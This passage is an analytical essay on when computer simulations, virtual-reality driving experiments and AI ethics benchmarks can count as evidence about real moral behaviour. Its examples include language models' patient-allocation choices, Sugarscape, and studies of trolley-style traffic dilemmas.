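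The second experiment used eight kinds of patient, each aged 30 or 70, who drank rarely or heavily and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who drank rarely. The 289 people usually put age first, but could favour an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

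The experiment used only two ages, 40 years apart, so it can't distinguish strict priority between age and drinking from a heavy weight on one of them. The models' choices look like strict priority, with no trade-off between the two. But if DeepSeek's choice flipped when the age gap shrank to five years, it would be making a trade-off. Narrowing the gap step by step would show which rule the models follow.

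When given the option of tossing a coin, people used it fairly often and the models hardly ever did. Yet GPT-4o can give a neutral answer, since it chose "No preference" every time in Khan and colleagues' comparison of countries. It may treat nationality as irrelevant and age as relevant, or the wording may matter, since having no preference is different from leaving a life to chance. People's coin tosses are also ambiguous. People may think that both patients have an equal claim, but Hosseini told Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, that they may be indecisive because they don't want to accept agency.

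Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on people's decisions. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent accuracy in predicting choices between two patients, about as accurate as a simple decision tree. When the coin was available, the trained models began to use it, but more than 60 per cent of their tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They did not toss it in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

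## When is a simulation evidence about the real world?

A simulation is evidence about the real world only if whatever produced its result also operates there. Running the program on more seeds can't establish that, because every seed uses the same rules. How much this matters depends on which of the four questions the experimenter is asking:

| Question | Evidence it needs | What would undermine the answer |
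|---|---|---|
| What does the algorithm do? | Correct code and a wide range of test cases | A bug, or a kind of case that nobody ran |
| What would a society be like if everyone used it? | Rules for the world that resemble real ones, and a result that survives reasonable changes to them | A realistic change to the rules that reverses the result |
| How do people actually behave? | Observations of people that the builders didn't use to make the model | A different model that predicts the same observations equally well |
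| Which acts are right? | A moral premise, as well as facts about consequences | A good reason to reject the premise |

People go wrong when they use evidence for one kind of claim to support another. The Sugarscape studies, for example, show a good deal about what Bentham's formula does on a grid of sugar and spice, but a conclusion about human societies would need evidence that those studies don't provide.

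### Verification and validation

Modellers verify a simulation by checking that the code does what its specification says, and validate it by checking that the model resembles what it represents. A short program in *Towards Computer Simulations of Virtue Ethics* (Lasquety-Reyes, 2019) illustrates the difference. Each agent has a justice score from 0 to 100. Whenever an agent trades, the program draws a random number, and the agent cheats if the number is at least as high as its score. Cheating lowers the score by 1 and honesty raises it by 1, because virtue ethics holds that people become just by acting justly.

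Verification would find two errors here. First, the program stores the score under one name and looks it up under another, so it would stop at the first trade. Second, the random number can be anything from 1 to 101, so an agent with a perfect score of 100 would still cheat in 2 of every 101 trades. A programmer could catch this by holding the score at 100 for 10,000 trades and finding about 200 cases of cheating instead of none. Neither error affects the paper's argument, which uses the program only as an illustration, but the second could distort a study of whether just agents prosper.

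Correcting the code would not make the model true of people. An agent with a score of v is honest in about v per cent of trades, so its score changes by about (2v − 100)/100 per trade on average. Scores above 50 therefore tend to rise, and those below 50 tend to fall. An agent that starts at 75 will almost certainly become completely honest, and one that starts at 25 will almost certainly become a habitual cheat. As a result, a population with a wide spread of scores splits into these two groups whatever random seed is used.

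That result is reproducible and robust, yet adding one plausible rule removes it. Lasquety-Reyes suggests elsewhere that punishment might teach a cheat a lesson. If being caught raised an agent's score by 1 instead of lowering it, and the other agents caught more than half of all cheating, even the worst cheats would drift towards honesty. Running the simulation with more random seeds would never reveal this, and only evidence about people could show which version is closer to the truth.

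*The Ethics of Computer Modeling and Simulation* (Shults, Wildman and Dignum, 2018) describes a model that was tested against real-world data. It simulates changes in religious belief, using agents with the characteristics of real people who answered an international survey. The builders tuned it to match the changes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2000. They then used it to predict changes between 2000 and 2010 in 22 countries, half of which were not used in the tuning. Its predictions were up to three times as accurate as those of linear regression, a standard statistical method.

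This is a demanding test, since a model that merely fitted the quirks of the first decade would probably have failed in the second. A different model, with different causes, could still predict just as well. Kremer-Herman and Gupta's check of their Sugarscape was much less demanding, because they compared it only with the original simulation. The German kidney simulator reproduced what had happened to real patients.

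In practice, the two kinds of checking overlap. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that modellers often can't check the code and the model separately, because they can only compare the combined output with reality. If that output looks right, a bug may be offsetting the error from a bad assumption. The philosopher of science Till Grüne-Yanoff has argued that artificial societies often can't fully explain real events because they haven't been validated, and sometimes can't be.

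### Are some theories easier to simulate?

Shults and colleagues suggest that consequentialism appeals to computer scientists and engineers because their work invites utilitarian analysis and focuses on concrete results. They offer no survey of engineers' views, but the suggestion is plausible because a simulation records what happened, and a consequentialist can judge an act from that record without knowing the agent's motive.

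Lasquety-Reyes argues that rival theories can be simulated too, and sketches how to program several of them. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow, so a Kantian agent would run its own simulation of everyone performing the act it was considering. A caring parent would monitor its child's health and take greater risks to find food as the child weakened. A just agent would turn down most opportunities to cheat.

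The Kantian agent, as sketched, still judges acts by their outcomes. It accepts an act only if the imagined world is "sustainable and balanced", and one suggested test of balance is that everyone owns at least 1 per cent of the wealth and nobody owns more than 10 per cent. No society of more than 100 agents can pass that test, so a Kantian among Sugarscape's 250 agents would have to refuse every act. More importantly, the test has the agent judge a rule by the distribution of wealth it leads to, whereas Kant asked whether a person could will the rule as a universal law.

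An experimenter who ranks simulated societies by survival or wealth has already assumed that consequences are what matters, even if some agents are programmed to follow a rival theory. An agent that starves because it refuses to steal counts as a failure under this ranking, though a Kantian might think it acted rightly.

Experimenters can reduce this problem by recording things that the theory's opponents care about, such as killings, thefts and broken promises. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski, for example, counted combat deaths in Sugarscape. Someone who believes in a strict duty not to kill has more reason to give weight to the utilitarians' lower rate of killing than to their larger population.

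### Scenarios, proxies and missing motives

The choice of scenarios can determine which rule performs best in a simulation, even if the experimenter doesn't intend it. Suppose that rule A saves three more lives than rule B in each famine year, while B saves one more than A in each ordinary year. Over ten simulated years, B saves six more lives in total if one year is a famine, but A saves ten more if five are. The rules tie when a quarter of the years are famines. If the experimenter publishes that figure, readers can compare it with how often real famines occur. Simulations that replay patient records largely avoid this problem, because the mix of cases comes from the hospital's actual patients.

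Another objection is that simulated welfare is only a proxy, something an experimenter measures in place of what they care about. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) accepts that proxies can be useful if they represent the real target and researchers know what they are measuring. Researchers can judge a flawed proxy by asking whether including what it omits would strengthen or weaken the result. Mascaro and colleagues acknowledged that their health score for a rape left out long-term trauma and the suffering of relatives and friends. Including these would strengthen their conclusion that rape is wrong. Their conclusion that suicide can be ethical in a famine is less secure, because the grief of relatives counts against it.

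Simulated agents also lack most human motives and relationships. Lasquety-Reyes proposes giving them physical, emotional, cognitive and social parts that can conflict. An agent might crave three units of food when its neighbours eat two, and grow angry enough to attack someone when it gets less. Temperance would then mean restraining the appetite or the anger, and praise from other agents could strengthen the habit. This is closer to what philosophers mean by a virtue than a single score is. But the modeller must choose how strong the craving is, how quickly anger rises and how much praise matters, so the richer model needs more evidence to validate it.

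Mascaro and colleagues told critics of their simple agents to "go forth and simulate better!" That is a good reply to anyone who thinks simplicity rules out simulation. But only accurate detail improves a model, and we can learn more from a crude model with the right causes than from an elaborate one that gets them wrong.

Missing institutions may matter even more than missing emotions. Sugarscape has no police or courts, so an agent's own principles are almost the only thing that keeps it from killing. When Milkowski and colleagues added a small basic income, greedy societies survived as often as utilitarian ones. The advantage a moral algorithm has in a lawless world may therefore shrink where institutions already provide some of the same benefits.

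### Can a benchmark measure how ethical a system is?

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is, or show that one system is more ethical than another. A benchmark is a set of test cases with a method of scoring the answers. Many proposed benchmarks use moral dilemmas, which philosophers devised to expose conflicts between theories and intuitions, and which have no agreed right answer. Researchers sometimes substitute data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, but a car that matches the survey only agrees with the people who took it.

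Their deeper objection is that a tester who marks an answer as correct must assume moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions. The tester must also assume that people can know these facts. Some philosophers reject moral realism because they think all moral claims are false, and others because they think moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false.

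LaCroix and Luccioni consider the reply that a program can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They answer that this works because people agree about what a unicorn looks like. A benchmark that relied on similar agreement about morality would measure social conventions.

The argument succeeds against the unqualified claim that algorithm A is more ethical than algorithm B. It doesn't affect the claim that A injures fewer people than B in a given set of scenarios, which is true or false regardless of what morality is. Readers who care about injuries can draw the moral conclusion themselves. This is compatible with LaCroix and Luccioni's own proposal, which recommends asking how well a system matches stated values and whose values they are.

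Some comparisons between planners require very little moral agreement. In the Munich tests, the survey-weighted planner caused less harm than the standard one to the car's own passengers, to pedestrians and cyclists, and to people in other vehicles. Anyone who judges planners by harm to these groups must prefer it, whatever weight they give each group. Compared with the selfish planner, however, it caused less harm to pedestrians and cyclists but more to the other two groups, so which of those planners is better depends on the weights.

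LaCroix and Luccioni add that a benchmark would fail even if moral realism were true, because no set of tests can include all of the world's endless rare situations. The problem is more serious when comparing algorithms. Suppose algorithm A saves one more life than algorithm B in every 1,000 ordinary runs, but loses 200 more in an emergency that arises once in 100,000 runs. Over 100,000 runs, A would on average save about 100 fewer lives than B. But a test of 10,000 random runs has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such emergency, so A would probably look better.

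Testers can search for emergencies deliberately, as Akintunde and colleagues propose, but they can't be sure of finding them all. Missing some rare cases limits how far a comparison extends, but the comparison is still meaningful. Engineers can't test a car's brakes on every surface, for example, but they can establish which brakes stop sooner on wet and dry roads if they limit their claims to the surfaces they tested.

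### What simulation can do

A single run can refute a general claim, if the code is correct. The altruist societies that died out in Sugarscape are counterexamples to the claim that a society always thrives if its members care only about others. A defender could reply that the claim was only about human beings, but would then have to explain what keeps human altruists from dying out too.

Simulations can also show that something is possible. Small groups whose beliefs and practices require great sacrifice, including violent extremists, can last for generations, which is puzzling. In a model that Shults and colleagues describe, agents decide whether to join or leave such a group based on how successful others are. The model's builders varied the main parameters together and found that these groups could survive within a larger population under a wide range of conditions. The most important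 route to stability combined great sacrifice with a charismatic and consistent leader. The model refutes the idea that such groups must die out, but it doesn't show that real ones survive for this reason.

Some experiments would be wrong to carry out on people, such as causing a famine to see who shares food. Others are impossible, such as observing the same person both performing an act and refraining from it at the same moment. In a simulation, a programmer can make that comparison by copying the world just before the act, then allowing the act in one copy and preventing it in the other.

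Mascaro and colleagues considered forking a simulation in this way but rejected it as impractical. Lasquety-Reyes thinks it would have suited their act utilitarianism better than comparing whole populations. The experimenter would need to run each copy forward many times with different random numbers, because a chance event could make a single pair diverge later.

Lasquety-Reyes also describes simulations as more precise counterparts of philosophers' thought experiments. In a thought experiment, the philosopher often just states what would happen next. A programmer has to write rules that produce the outcome, and other people can change those rules and run the program again. The cheating model would be hard to assess in words, because "people become just by acting justly" sounds harmless. Once the idea is written as a numerical rule, anyone can work out that it splits the population in two.

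### What people do in virtual traffic

Researchers can use virtual-reality experiments to compare a simple scoring model with human choices. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues had 105 people drive a virtual car. Two obstacles appeared ahead, one in each lane, and the driver had either one or four seconds to choose which to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals, individual people and groups.

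The researchers' model gives every obstacle a single value, v. Leaving aside small effects of the lanes, the probability that a driver spares x and hits y is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vₓ − vᵧ)))

When drivers had four seconds to decide, the model's value for a boy was 2.76 and for a man 2.12, so it predicts that drivers will spare the boy rather than the man about 65 per cent of the time. The model correctly predicted about 92 per cent of the choices held back from fitting when drivers had four seconds, and 81 per cent when they had one.

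These figures slightly overstate how well the model did, because the researchers excluded three people whose choices contradicted its predictions more than half the time. Including them would lower the 92 per cent by less than three points. Many of the pairs were also easy, which is a bigger reason for caution. A cruder model, which gave the same value to everything in each of five broad categories, did almost as well. The results are good evidence that drivers put people before animals and animals before objects, but much weaker evidence of how drivers choose between two people.

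Time pressure seems to have mostly caused mistakes. When one lane was empty, drivers still hit the obstacle in the other lane 2.8 per cent of the time with four seconds to respond, and 12 per cent of the time with one second. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether these errors fully explained why choices were less consistent with one second, or whether people's priorities also became less clear.

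*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) describes another driving experiment, in which drivers had two seconds to avoid five pedestrians. Even when the other path was empty, only 62.5 per cent managed it. A driver who hit the five people may have failed to steer in time, so the collision is weak evidence about the driver's values.

### Saying and doing

People's answers to a written dilemma can differ greatly from what they do in virtual reality. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, saving five people means pushing someone in front of the trolley. Francis and colleagues found that 10 per cent of those who read a description said they would push, while 70 per cent of those in virtual reality did. Each group had only 20 people, but a larger repeat gave similar results. Pucci and Gagliardi's review of 29 papers also includes smaller gaps, such as 31 per cent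 in text and 43 per cent in virtual reality.

Virtual behaviour may not match real behaviour. In the experiment by Francis and colleagues, a recorded voice told participants that they could push the man, so the idea didn't come from them. Nobody who pushed him faced prison, and drivers who sacrificed themselves in other experiments lost nothing. In one of those experiments, 70 per cent of drivers gave up their own virtual lives to save five to seven pedestrians, but none of the 15 participants in another did so.

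More convincing virtual scenes might produce better evidence, but they could also do more harm. Some philosophers argue that if it would be wrong to put people through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to do so in a virtual setting that feels real. A simulated society made up only of programs avoids this problem, but it leaves out the people whose behaviour is in question.

People make almost the same choices in text and in virtual reality when the dilemma is about which person a car should hit. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies that varied the realism of the scene and the time to decide, one of which also compared a headset with an ordinary screen. Across the conditions, people spared children about 90 per cent of the time and the elderly about 10 per cent. The main exception was that, in one study, people valued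 the elderly more highly in realistic scenes than in text.

The researchers point out that in the footbridge dilemma, saving more lives means breaking a rule against killing, whereas in traffic dilemmas people mostly compare victims. A survey may therefore be enough to learn whom people would spare, but not whether they would kill.

Ordinary driving produces a different pattern again. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked 457 professional ethicists to judge minor incidents, such as a parent speeding up to beat a red light on the way to school. Some read a description and others watched a computer-generated video of the same events. The table shows how much each good feature raised their approval, on a scale from 1 to 10:

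| Feature | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| The driver has a good character | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| The driver obeys the traffic rule | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| Nobody has a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Outcomes mattered a good deal to people who read the text but had no detectable effect on people who watched the video. Obeying the rule lowered approval among readers and raised it among viewers. Readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the driver, while viewers saw the violation itself.

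Ethicists who favoured consequentialism did not give detectably more weight to outcomes than other ethicists. Cecchini and colleagues take this convergence as support for designing self-driving cars around shared ethical judgements. But the designers would first have to decide whether to use the judgements ethicists make when they read about a scenario or when they watch it, since the two differ on whether drivers should obey the rules.

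### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even a perfect record of human choices would not settle how a car should behave. In a commentary on the 2017 driving study, Keeling (2017) objects that Sütfeld and colleagues either infer what ought to happen from what does happen, or assume without argument that snap decisions determine what is right. People who program cars have time to think, unlike drivers in an emergency, so it is reasonable to expect programmers to make better decisions. Keeling would start from a developed moral theory, such as utilitarianism.

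Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, deny that they want cars to copy people unreflectively. They point out that philosophers haven't agreed on a theory, and that utilitarianism might tell a car to hit a cyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because the one without would suffer more. They think people's observed choices can help where theories conflict, supply starting values for a car's calculations, draw attention to things that theories neglect, such as animals, and show where a theory clashes with a society's intuitions.

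These are reasonable uses, but the first two depend on the moral premise that widely shared intuitions deserve some weight. A widely shared intuition can still be a prejudice. In the 2019 studies, the victim's age influenced people's choices more than anything else, but a German government commission has ruled out considering age or sex when a self-driving car faces such a dilemma. The commission could accept those findings and still be right to reject age as a reason for choosing whom to hit.

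A well-validated model doesn't remove the need for a moral premise either. Shults argues that if improving conditions for as many groups as possible is an important part of the good, it may be right to use the model of religious belief to find ways of promoting secularism. The model's successful predictions support its account of how belief changes, but they don't show that secular societies are better to live in (Shults relies on other research for that) or that it is acceptable to engineer people's beliefs to improve society. Someone who thinks people have a right to form their beliefs without such interference could accept all the predictions and still reject the plan.
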